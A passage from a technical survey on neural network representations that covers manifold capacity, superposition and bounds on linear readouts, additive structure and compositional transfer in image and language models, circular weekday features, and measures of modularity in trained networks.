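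Clouds in real networks are not balls, so the 2017 theory replaces each one with a ball that has about the same capacity. To do this, it finds the cloud's anchor point, which is the point that constrains the best boundary. The anchor point moves around the cloud as the positions and labels of the other clouds change. Its typical distance from the cloud's centre gives the ball's effective radius, and the number of directions in which it spreads gives the effective dimension. Parts of a cloud that rarely constrain a boundary therefore matter little, and the effective dimension can be much smaller than an ordinary measurement of variance suggests.

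The theory assumes clouds in random positions, which limits how directly it applies to trained networks. A newer approach starts from the data and divides the number of clouds by their "critical dimension", a measure of how many dimensions are needed on average to separate them (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026). *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies manifold capacity to language models while they reason, but describes such applications as being at an early stage.

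Manifold capacity also concerns random labellings of the clouds, and colour is not a random labelling. An additive layout of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions has about a million clouds, but random labels can be separated for only about 40 points in that space. Its capacity is therefore very low, but all 20 concepts remain readable if the clouds are small. So a representation can have a low capacity score and still allow perfect readouts of the concepts that matter.

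### A theorem about two clouds

Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, argues that the clouds of two classes almost always become separable as the dimension grows. The theorem assumes that the units vary independently within each class and that the two classes have different averages. It also assumes that each class's total variance stays below a fixed limit however many units there are, a condition meant to reflect that a class varies in only a few ways.

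Suppose a readout's weight vector w has length 1. If w is random and there are n units, the variance of a class's scores is on average the class's total variance divided by n, so each class's scores shrink into a narrow band. Zhang also requires w to give the two classes different average scores. By the theorem, a random member of the higher-scoring class will then outscore a random member of the other with a probability as close to 1 as we like, given enough units.

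As stated, these assumptions are too weak. For a random w, the gap between the average scores shrinks as fast as the bands do, so adding units doesn't help. Zhang recognises that a random w is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the averages, and recommends building w around that difference. But suppose the first unit's activity is normally distributed within each class, with the class averages one standard deviation apart, and every other unit is constant. All the assumptions hold, yet even the best readout orders a random pair correctly only 76 percent of the time, however many constant units we add.

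The argument holds if the difference between the classes is spread over many units that each contribute a little of the variance. A readout along that difference then keeps the whole gap between the classes while the noise averages out. The number of units matters less than how widely the signal is spread across them. Zhang leaves the number of dimensions needed in practice to future work.

### More features than dimensions

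If all 2^k combinations occur, k concepts need at least k dimensions. That would severely limit a language model, which has to track an enormous number of people, places and topics. But a paragraph mentions only a few of them, so almost none of the possible combinations occur. Researchers who study language models usually call such concepts features, and a feature is active when it is present in the input. We write m for the number of features and s for the number active at once.

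This sparsity lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, and the representation of an input is the sum of the directions of its active features. If the number of features m is larger than the number of dimensions N, the directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly perpendicular. Each feature's readout then picks up a small contribution from every other active feature, called interference.

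Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each input is represented by a point, the sum of its active features' directions. If we score each feature by taking the dot product of the point with that feature's direction, one active feature gives scores of 1, −½ and −½, and two give ½, ½ and −1. A threshold of ¼ identifies the active features in both cases, and also when none is active. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the point is the same as when none is active, so no readout can tell these two inputs apart.

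The layout therefore handles seven of the eight combinations, the most that three linear readouts in a plane can separate. Superposition is still subject to the limit on dimensions, but the combination it can't handle hardly ever occurs if features are sparse.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn such layouts by themselves. The networks were trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, setting negative outputs to zero. When five features were usually active, a network with two dimensions gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became active less often, the network stored more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other regular shapes. Without the step that set negative outputs to zero, the network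 never stored more features than it had dimensions.

The work made superposition a common explanation of why a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. Mixed responses are also weak evidence of superposition, because the units in the rotated square have them even though its colour and shape directions don't overlap.

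### Storing features and reading them

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the point is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover each feature from that point. For m features with at most s active, they compare how many dimensions the two require:

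| What must be possible | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Recovering the features by any method | s·log(m/s) is enough |
| Recovering each feature with a linear readout | s²·log m is enough, and at least (s²/log s)·log(m/s) is necessary |

The first row is a result from 2006 in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The second row is new. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling s, the number of features active at once, roughly doubles the required dimensions in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second.

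The gap exists because a linear readout can't separate interference from signal. If the readout must be accurate to within ε, each of the s active features may contribute at most ε/s of interference, because in the worst case they all shift the score in the same direction. A typical overlap between random directions in N dimensions is about 1/√N, so making it s times smaller takes s² times as many dimensions.

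A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by considering all the features together. The method behind the 2006 result searches for feature values that add up exactly to the observed point and have the smallest total size. If "cat" alone accounts for the whole point, the method assigns no value to "dog", even though the two directions overlap. The directions therefore don't have to be so close to perpendicular, but they must still meet conditions that keep different sparse combinations distinct.

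The lower bound holds for every choice of feature directions and linear readouts. To prove it, Garg and colleagues arrange the response of every readout to every feature in an m × m matrix. Each readout must respond strongly to its own feature, so the diagonal entries are close to 1. The matrix has rank at most N, and a theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have some large entries off the diagonal.

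The proof applies this theorem to every large subset of the features, so each subset contains at least one interfering pair. A result from graph theory then implies that, if N is too small, some readout interferes with at least 2s features. At least s of these shift its score in the same direction. Activating s of those features together produces an error of more than ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readouts work.

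Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when a readout only has to detect whether a feature is present, rather than reproduce its value, provided that s is less than √m. In this setting, features are either present or absent, and each readout compares a score with a threshold. Applying an increasing nonlinear function to the score doesn't help. The gap therefore also applies to separability by a flat boundary.

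### Every input or nearly every input

The bound for linear readouts requires success on every possible set of s active features, including the set that interferes most. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) finds that a number of dimensions proportional to s, rather than s², is enough to read a given set of features with high probability when the directions are random. Random overlaps are as often positive as negative, so most of them cancel, and the sum of s overlaps is typically √s times the size of a single overlap rather than s times.

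Both papers give explicit formulas, so we can compare them for a million features. In the following table, there is no noise, and the readouts must be accurate to within ½, which is enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. A randomly chosen set of directions has at most a 1 percent chance of failing this requirement.

| Features active at once | Dimensions that suffice for every set | Dimensions that suffice for a given set |
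|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 150 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 460 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 230,000 | 4,600 |

These numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. In a layer of realistic size, with a few thousand dimensions, linear readouts could recover up to about 30 active features from a million on nearly every input, but the worst-case guarantee, which covers every input, holds for only about three. Vompa tested predictions of the first kind in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. A slightly more precise version of the formula closely matched the measured failure rates when failures were rare.

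The exceptions matter for transfer. There are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose ten features from a million, so even 1 percent of them is about 3 × 10^51 combinations. The failures in a trained network also needn't be random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that a network may give them similar directions. Each then helps in reading the other, but "Christmas in July" becomes harder to read. A layout that is efficient for familiar combinations can therefore fail on the unfamiliar ones that a test of transfer would use.

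Random directions work so well in these results because of additive structure as well as high dimension. Superposition assigns a random direction to each feature, not to each combination, and then adds the directions up. This addition lets it use far fewer dimensions. If a layer instead placed each combination of ten features at random, reading a single feature would require a number of dimensions about 50 digits long, even after accounting for each feature's rarity.

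Superposition weakens the case for perpendicular directions. Linear readouts can work if each is nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, even when the feature directions themselves are almost parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding the same long vector to every feature's direction and a second long vector to every readout. With suitable lengths, any two feature directions have a cosine above 0.9, but the readouts remain accurate.

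This layout requires long vectors. If every feature direction and every readout has a length close to 1, the directions become nearly perpendicular again. The layout also shows only that good readouts exist. A network trained on some of the combinations may not find them, just as gradient descent missed a working readout in the skewed parallelogram.

Computing new features in superposition is harder than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any task in a certain family of yes-or-no functions. A fixed-depth network of this kind with layers of width N can compute at most about N²/log N outputs, even though a layer could store exponentially many features. Known constructions come fairly close to this limit. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), one computes about N^(3/2) features per layer,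 and another gets close to N² by applying a threshold after each stage to remove accumulated interference.

### Composition against superposition

Researchers often call all these codes "distributed representations", meaning that each item involves many units and each unit helps to represent many items. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two strategies that the term covers. Composition represents an item by combining independent features, such as red and circle. Superposition puts more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Olah sets aside a third sense, in which the features are only rotated so that they don't line up with individual units, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged.

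The note takes its examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways of representing coloured shapes with units that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. In a dense code, each of the 16 coloured shapes is assigned a binary number, which takes only four units.

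Each of these codes uses fewer units than the one before, but they don't form a gradual progression from local to distributed, because they differ in what a linear readout can do. The local code is a larger one-hot layout, so a readout can pick out any set of coloured shapes. The compositional code is additive, so a readout cannot compute an exclusive-or of colour and shape. The dense code's numbering is arbitrary, so red items usually end up scattered over the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Linear readouts can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings of those corners.

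Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A layer of 20 on-or-off units has 1,048,576 possible states. It can use all of them to represent 20 features that combine freely, which leaves no state for anything else. Or it can assign each state to a different item and store about a million unrelated items, but then the items can't combine, and identifying them requires a nonlinear readout.

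The two can be mixed if only a few features are active at a time. The layer can then represent additional features with the states that would otherwise represent many features at once. In Thorpe's remaining example, colours share one group of units and shapes share another, so the colour directions overlap with each other, as do the shape directions. Any colour can still combine with any shape, but two colours can't be active at once without interference.

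Some descriptions of distributed representations credit them with both generalising to new combinations and storing more features than there are units. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, and argues that the two trade off against each other. The bounds on linear readouts quantify this tradeoff, because a layer of fixed width can hold more features only if fewer of them are active together.

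A linear probe can read "red" perfectly from the local code by adding up the units for the red square, the red circle and the other red shapes. Olah nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to say that the code has a feature for red, since the red items share only the label that the probe assigns them. With 16 coloured shapes, even a layer with no structure has enough dimensions for such a probe to succeed. But with 20 freely varying concepts and a few thousand dimensions, accurate probes for every concept on all the combinations would be strong evidence that the layout follows the concepts.

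## Whether trained models have additive structure, and whether it predicts transfer

Representations can be arranged by concept and still be far from a sum of parts. Uselis and colleagues prove that if readouts are exactly stable, the representations have exactly additive structure and exact right angles, but real readouts are not exactly stable. Researchers therefore have to measure how much additive structure trained networks have and whether networks with more of it transfer better. "Separable" here means that a readout works on combinations absent from its training data.

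Uselis and colleagues measured additive structure and transfer in three families of pretrained image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They tested the models on datasets in which several concepts vary systematically. One of these, dSprites, shows simple figures that vary in shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour.

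### Computing the additive fit

To estimate the parts, they subtract the average of all points from every point and then average the red points to get a vector for red, the circle points to get a vector for circle, and so on. The predicted point for a red circle is the red vector plus the circle vector. The fit is

R² = 1 − (squared distances from actual to predicted points) / (squared distances from actual points to their average),

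with both quantities summed over the dataset. The upright square scores 1. In the one-hot layout, the red circle lies at (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) relative to the average, but the prediction is (½, 0, 0, −½), and R² comes out at ⅔.

Before this calculation, the researchers fit linear probes for the concepts and keep only the part of each point that lies along the probes' weight vectors, because a pretrained model also encodes much about a picture that the dataset's concepts don't cover. They then whiten the result, rescaling it so that every remaining direction has the same variance, to prevent one high-variance direction from dominating the score. If an additive direction carried 99 percent of the variance and a non-additive one carried 1 percent, R² would be 0.99 before whitening and 0.5 after it.

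The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random network. The ranges overlap because scores vary by dataset, but every model beat the random network on every dataset. Scores were similar across models, and all were well short of 1. A random network would be expected to score above zero, since random nonlinear units preserve much of the additive structure in their input.

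A one-hot code, which has no shared parts, provides a point of comparison for the score. For k two-valued concepts, its points vary equally along 2^k − 1 perpendicular axes. Each concept has one axis, and the other axes correspond to exclusive-ors of two or more concepts. Only the k single-concept axes are additive, so the additive share of the variance is k/(2^k − 1).

| Two-valued concepts | Combinations | Additive share of a one-hot code |
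|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 16 | 27% |
| 6 | 64 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% |

An R² of 0.5 would therefore be worse than a lookup table's score for two concepts and far better than its score for six. But the published scores can't be compared with the values in this table, because the projection changes what they measure. Suppose we fit probes to every combination in a one-hot code. The colour probe gives the units for red items a weight of 1 and the units for blue items a weight of −1. Projecting the points onto k such weight vectors puts them at the corners of a k-dimensional cube, so R² is exactly 1, even though the code is a lookup table. If we instead fit the probes to a random tenth of a large set of combinations, the remaining combinations all project to nearly the same point, and R² falls to about 0.1.

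Whitening without projection would also be uninformative, but for a different reason. If a layer has enough dimensions that no combination's point is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), whitening turns any layout into a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. A nearly additive code would then get the same score as a one-hot code. The untrained network is a better baseline for the published scores than the table is.

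The directions of different concepts were also only partly orthogonal. Their average cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models (about 84 degrees) and 0.32 in an untrained encoder (about 71 degrees), so training appears to move different concepts closer to right angles. Directions belonging to the same concept had an average cosine of about 0.54. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have an average cosine of only about 0.025, ignoring sign, so concepts in the pretrained models probably still overlap more than random directions would.

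Even overlaps of this size can add up to an error when readouts are trained on a cross. If six two-valued concepts have steps of equal length, a cosine of −0.1 between the colour step and each of the others is enough to put the combination that differs from the anchor in every concept exactly on the colour boundary.

### Does the fit predict transfer?

To measure transfer, Uselis and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each concept on 10 percent of the combinations and tested it on another 10 percent. On all three datasets in this comparison, models with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the untrained encoder scored low on both measures. The relationship held when they varied the share of combinations used for training, and also when they replaced the fitted readouts with encodings of captions.

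Part of this correlation may come from how the score is constructed. The projection uses the probes' weights, so R² depends on where the probes place unseen combinations. Probes trained on only a tenth of a one-hot code's combinations perform at chance on the rest, and the code's R² drops to 0.1 for the same reason. Other codes whose probes fail on new combinations will also tend to get low projected scores. The test with captions is more independent, since nobody fitted its readouts to the dataset's pictures. But the models differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

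Controlled training gives better evidence about where the structure comes from. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks from scratch to report two concepts, such as the colour and identity of a digit, and varied which combinations the networks saw during training. They selected the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, which made the conditions generous.

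With three values per concept and two training combinations per value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy on unseen ones fell by 27 to 95 percent. Some concepts transferred much better than others in the same dataset. Accuracy fell by only 3 percent for orientation in one dataset and by about 78 percent for digits in another.

Quadrupling the number of pictures did little to close the gap. The test was hard, though, because each value appeared in only one combination, so the two concepts were perfectly correlated however many pictures there were.

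Adding combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases, which depend on the share of combinations in the training data:

| Share of combinations seen | Linear readout fitted to all combinations | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Beginning to form | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

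In the middle phase, both concepts are jointly readable, but the network's own readouts were trained on only some combinations and make errors on the others. *Beyond Decodability* reports the same pattern.

These R² values involve no projection or whitening, so they aren't comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 of the pretrained models. A better baseline is a lookup table that gives each combination its own one-hot vector. For two concepts with n values each, its additive share is 2/(n + 1), or 0.18 for ten values, so a score above 0.8 is well beyond this baseline. Wider coverage could still improve accuracy for reasons other than additive structure, since it also leaves fewer combinations that differ much from those seen in training.

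Uselis and colleagues also prove that two training combinations per value are enough for perfect transfer if the representation is additive and the vectors are as independent as an additive code allows. The combinations must also link all the values. If red and blue appear only with circles and triangles, and green and yellow only with squares and stars, the data don't determine how the two groups relate to each other.

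They applied this method to frozen pretrained models. From two combinations per value, they estimated a vector for each value and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On rendered pictures of animals, all the models identified the background more than 90 percent of the time. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no model was close to perfect on every concept. Since a model can be additive for some concepts and not for others, a single R² for the whole model does not show differences that matter when reading out a particular concept.

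### What a readout can do with a fixed code

The readouts discussed so far only identify a concept. Many tasks require combining concepts, and an additive representation doesn't guarantee transfer on those tasks. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work out which tasks a linear readout can transfer on when the representation stays fixed.

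Their theory covers representations in which the similarity of two inputs, measured by the dot product of their points, depends only on how many concept values they share. A table of these similarities is called a kernel. The upright square, the rotated square and the one-hot layout all qualify, but the skewed parallelogram does not. Passing the points through a very wide network with random weights preserves this property, so the theory also applies to the random nonlinear mixing that the case for high dimension relies on.

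They prove that the score for a new input is a sum of separate values, one for each concept value and each partial combination that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. With three concepts, the score for a large red circle could include values for "large", "red" and "circle", and also one for "large red" if training included another large red item. The full combination contributes nothing because it never occurred. With two concepts, every new combination gets

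score = f(colour) + g(shape),

however nonlinear the mixing is. The extra dimensions let the readout fit any labelling of the training set, including exclusive-or, but they don't let it apply an exclusive-or to new pairs.

This explains why two tasks that look alike differ in difficulty. In one, the readout learns from some pairs which of two items ranks higher and must judge new pairs. Setting f to the first item's rank and g to minus the second item's rank solves it. In the other, the items fall into two hidden groups, and the readout must judge whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B are in one group and D and E in the other. The pairs AB and DE should get high scores, and AE and DB low ones. But both sets of pairs add up to

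f(A) + f(D) + g(B) + g(E),

so no choice of values can work if all four pairs are new. The contradiction is the same one that prevents a line from separating an exclusive-or.

A readout can fail even when a sum of values would solve the task. Suppose each item stands for a number from −4 to 4 and the target is the sum of the two numbers. Training includes only pairs that contain a zero. For the pair (3, 0), the readout has to produce 3, which it can store as a value for "first item is 3", a value for the whole pair, or some of each. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest total squared weights, which usually splits the 3 between the two. The part stored with the pair doesn't contribute to the answer for (3, 2), so that answer comes out too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

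For tasks of this type, they derive the exact factor by which answers to new pairs shrink:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single item, from 0 for a pure lookup table to ½ for a purely additive code. The variable p is the number of items that appear in every possible pairing during training. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the readout's answer to 4 + 4 is about 5.3. With the same S and p = 4, its answer is about 7.1. Only a purely additive code gives the right answer for every p. The raised square of coloured shapes has the same problem.

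The second failure can reverse every answer. In this task, an item has two features, each pointing to answer 1 or answer 2, and a context determines which feature counts. If training leaves out every item whose first feature points to 2 and whose second points to 1, a model may learn the simple shortcut of giving answer 1 in context 1 and answer 2 in context 2.

| First feature | Second feature | Right answer, context 1 | Right answer, context 2 | Where the shortcut works |
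|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Context 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Context 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | 1 (left out) | 2 | 1 | Neither |

The shortcut is right for two thirds of the training data, and the readout can memorise the rest, but the shortcut is always wrong on the left-out items. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that readouts in their models got all of these items right if the representation encoded pairs of concepts strongly enough relative to single concepts, and none right otherwise. Pairs matter because the correct rule assigns a value to each combination of a context and a feature, so additive structure alone is not enough, as in the banana example. When training included some items from the left-out group, the shortcut worked less often and many more representations succeeded.

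They then tested the theory on ordinary image networks, which change their representations during training. The inputs were photographs or handwritten digits placed side by side. In the addition task, answers to new pairs were again compressed towards zero. The compression was weaker when training covered more pairs. It was also weaker when the two images were further apart, which made the representation of the digits depend less on their combination. In the context task, the networks performed below chance when the whole group was missing. One of the larger training sets gave a result the theory did not predict, and the theory offers no numerical bounds for networks of this kind.

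Networks that learn new representations can also go beyond the theory's limits. *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization* (Lippl, 2025) reports that such networks can solve the hidden-groups task by learning an abstract representation of the relation between items, which a linear readout on a fixed code can't do.

### When later layers undo the separation

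An additive, orthogonal layer guarantees transfer for linear readouts attached to that layer. In a deep network, though, the layer usually feeds into more layers, which may use the points differently than a linear readout would. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, isolated this problem by giving a network inputs that were already separate.

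The network received a horizontal and a vertical coordinate on different units and had to draw a blurred spot at that position. Training included every value of each coordinate but left out all spots inside a square region, either in the middle of the picture or in a corner. The network largely failed to draw spots in the missing region, even though a linear readout could recover both coordinates from the input for those positions. It drew several spots at once, apparently by superimposing training pictures that shared one of the requested coordinates. The failure occurred with several ways of encoding the coordinates, including one unit per position and two units with graded activity.

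Liang and colleagues traced the failure through the layers. At each layer, they compared the step that the point makes when the horizontal coordinate changes slightly with the step for the vertical coordinate. Their factorisation score is

1 − |a·b| / (|a|² + |b|²),

where a and b are the two steps. The score is 1 when the steps are perpendicular and falls to ½ when they are parallel and equally long. It declined with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for the coordinates. The layers stretched and folded the space most noticeably around the missing region, where no training picture constrained them.

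This doesn't contradict the theorem about readouts, because drawing a spot is not a linear task. A picture of a spot is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one, and adding the two stripes instead gives a cross. The network has to learn the multiplication from examples, and it can fit the training pictures without learning a multiplication that works at every position.

Two remedies worked, and both made the network represent each coordinate as a pattern in the picture. The first gave every coordinate value its own picture-sized grid of weights and penalised complicated grids, so the grids became simple stripes. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

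The second remedy added pictures of single stripes to the training data and changed nothing else. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions, and adding some pictures of spots taught it to keep only the intersection. For pictures N pixels wide, about 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, while training on spots alone required a number of examples that grew roughly as N³.

Liang and colleagues caution that this is a toy task and that their remedies may not carry over to large models. But the result is a reason to be careful with probes, because finding well-separated concepts in a layer may be little help in predicting how the whole network will behave on a new combination.

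### Context in language models

Language models can be tested on whether their own behaviour transfers. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts a learning task from a study of the human hippocampus. In each trial, the model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and gets a reward if it is correct. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has learned each word separately must then relearn all four, while one that tracks a hidden context can reverse all its answers after one error, including for words it hasn't seen since the change.

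Zeng and Wang labelled a session "inference present" if accuracy was above chance on the first trial after that error. Language models met this criterion less often than people did, and larger models met it more often than smaller ones. The comparison went up to models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the gap with people may have changed. The analysis of internal representations covered only open-weight Llama and Qwen models.

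Two measures concern additive structure. One is how well a context readout transfers from some words to others. The other is the parallelism score, the average cosine between the steps that change the context for different words, which is 1 for a perfect parallelogram.

| Measure for context | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readout accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy on words not used to fit the readout | 0.754 | 0.850 |
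| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Word identity was almost perfectly readable in both kinds of session, so the difference is specific to context. The difference was clearest in the higher layers. A parallelism score of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between steps that would be parallel in an additive code, yet the readout still transferred with 85 percent accuracy. This agrees with the small worked examples, in which correct labels required only rough additivity.

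But context was also easier to decode in the successful sessions. Ordinary accuracy rose by 0.074 and transfer by 0.096, so much of the improvement in transfer could come from a stronger context signal rather than a better arrangement of it.

The interventions provide more direct evidence. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16 to 76 percent. The parallelism score for context, averaged over all layers, rose from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training objective included no geometric term. However, ordinary readout accuracy rose by 0.119 and transfer by only 0.075, so the gap between them widened.

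In a second experiment, they did the reverse and trained the models only to make the steps for context, response and outcome more parallel, not to predict the task sequences. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16 to 43 percent, and accuracy on the first trial after the error rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the constraint to the higher layers improved accuracy by about 0.21, while applying it to the lower layers made little difference.

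This is the strongest evidence here that additive geometry contributes to transfer rather than just accompanying it. The main doubt is that the constraint also gives the model information about context that the original training did not, because computing the steps requires each trial's context. Training a model to make context readable without making the steps parallel would help to separate the effect of this information from that of the geometry.

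### Concepts that need more than one direction

Much work on language models assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, and that moving further along it means more of the concept. Additive structure doesn't require this, because the vectors for a concept's values can form any shape. In the image models that Uselis and colleagues surveyed, ordered or continuous concepts such as size usually took up at most four directions, and often at most two, while concepts with unordered values took up more.

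*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, defines features that occupy several dimensions and can't be broken down into independent one-dimensional parts, and develops an automatic search for them. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the search found that the days of the week lie on a circle, as do the months of the year. A circle suits values that repeat, since Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday.

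Linear readouts can still pick out any single day, or any run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, but they can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. By Cover's formula, lines can produce 44 of the 128 possible labellings. To delete the day from the representation, an engineer has to remove the whole plane of the circle, because removing one direction would leave part of the information.

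Engels and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. This task needs more than additive structure. If the representation is the sum of a vector for the starting day and a vector for the number of days, a linear readout can recover both but can't in general compute the answer, which depends on the two together. With a two-day week, the task would be an exclusive-or. A network can compute the answer by rotating the day's point around the circle by an angle that depends on the number of days, but later layers must then combine the two concepts nonlinearly.

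Engels and colleagues also found that the circles represent time as continuous, which suggests that positions between two days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this with ordinary text. It collects nearly 50,000 excerpts that end in a weekday, replaces the final word with each of the seven days in turn, and compares the resulting points. If a point lies between Monday and Tuesday, the model may be representing a time between them, or the preceding text may have shifted all seven days together. Such a shared shift would be additive structure, with one vector for the day and another for the context. Researchers have to vary the context and the day separately to distinguish these explanations, because a plot of the days alone could look the same in either case.

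## Whether trained networks are modular, in neurons, subspaces or weights

An additive layer can spread its colour and shape directions over every unit, so additive structure doesn't show whether a network is modular. Theories of why modules form rely on pressures such as penalties on activity, or noise that grows with activity. Researchers have also looked for modules in the weights, individual units and representation-space directions of networks trained mainly to reduce errors. "Separable" here means either that linear readouts can recover each concept or, in studies that delete part of a representation, that one function can fail while another still works.

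### Clusters in the weights

One way to look for modules is to treat a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as the strengths of the links. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a set of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest. It examines networks trained on small images, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. After training and pruning, which removes some of the weights, these networks were more modular than untrained ones, and often more modular than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, made them much more modular.

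A cluster of strong connections may not correspond to any function that a person would recognise. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber instead started from chosen functions and used differentiable weight masks to search for the weights each one needs. A mask multiplies each trained weight by a number that further training can push towards 0 or 1. Comparing the masks for two functions shows how many weights they share.

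Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured how isolated clusters of units are. They grouped the units on both sides of a layer so that strongly connected units fell together, then calculated the share of the layer's total squared weight inside the groups. With random weights, k equal groups would contain about 1/k of the total. In a network trained to classify small photographs, two groups contained about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters "highly enmeshed" and report similar results for a small language model, Pythia-70m.

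These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Sixty percent is above chance, but the other 40 percent of the squared weight still runs between the groups. The 2020 study also pruned its networks, while Golechha and colleagues measured layers after ordinary training.

Tasks don't always require enmeshed weights. When Golechha and colleagues rewarded clustering during training, a one-layer network learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided into clusters. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) obtained separate modules for movement along different axes by penalising long connections.

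A clustering score based on weights can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. If units set negative sums to zero and leave positive sums unchanged, we can triple the weights and the baseline that feed into a unit and divide its outgoing weights by three without affecting the network's output. Suppose two units connect to two units in the next layer, all four connections have weight 1, and each cluster contains one unit from each layer. Half of the squared weight is then inside the clusters. By rescaling both units in the first cluster, we can raise the weight of the connection between them to 9 and the weights of the two crossing connections to 3, and compensate in the neighbouring layers. The share inside the clusters rises to 82 percent, but the network still computes the same function. Penalties on large weights discourage this uneven scaling, but we should still test what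 the clusters do before relying on a clustering score.

### Removing a function from a running network

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, a preprint from October 2026 by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, looks for modules in a layer's activity. For two functions, A and B, the researchers train a matrix Q that converts the list of unit activities into a new list of the same length, with a block for A, a block for B and a residual block for everything else.

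Q is a permutation of the units (which tests for unit-level modularity), a rotation, or an invertible map whose condition number (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest) is within a set limit.

In recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with linear readouts so that block A is sufficient for task A and block B for task B. They then run the network and intervene at every time step. They apply Q, set one block to zero, convert the list back into unit activities and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

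(smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended losses),

or zero if the result is negative. The intended loss for a task comes from removing its own block, and the unintended loss comes from removing the other block.

One set of ten networks received noisy motion and colour signals, along with a context signal that determined which of the two to report. With an invertible map, the average accuracies were:

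| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

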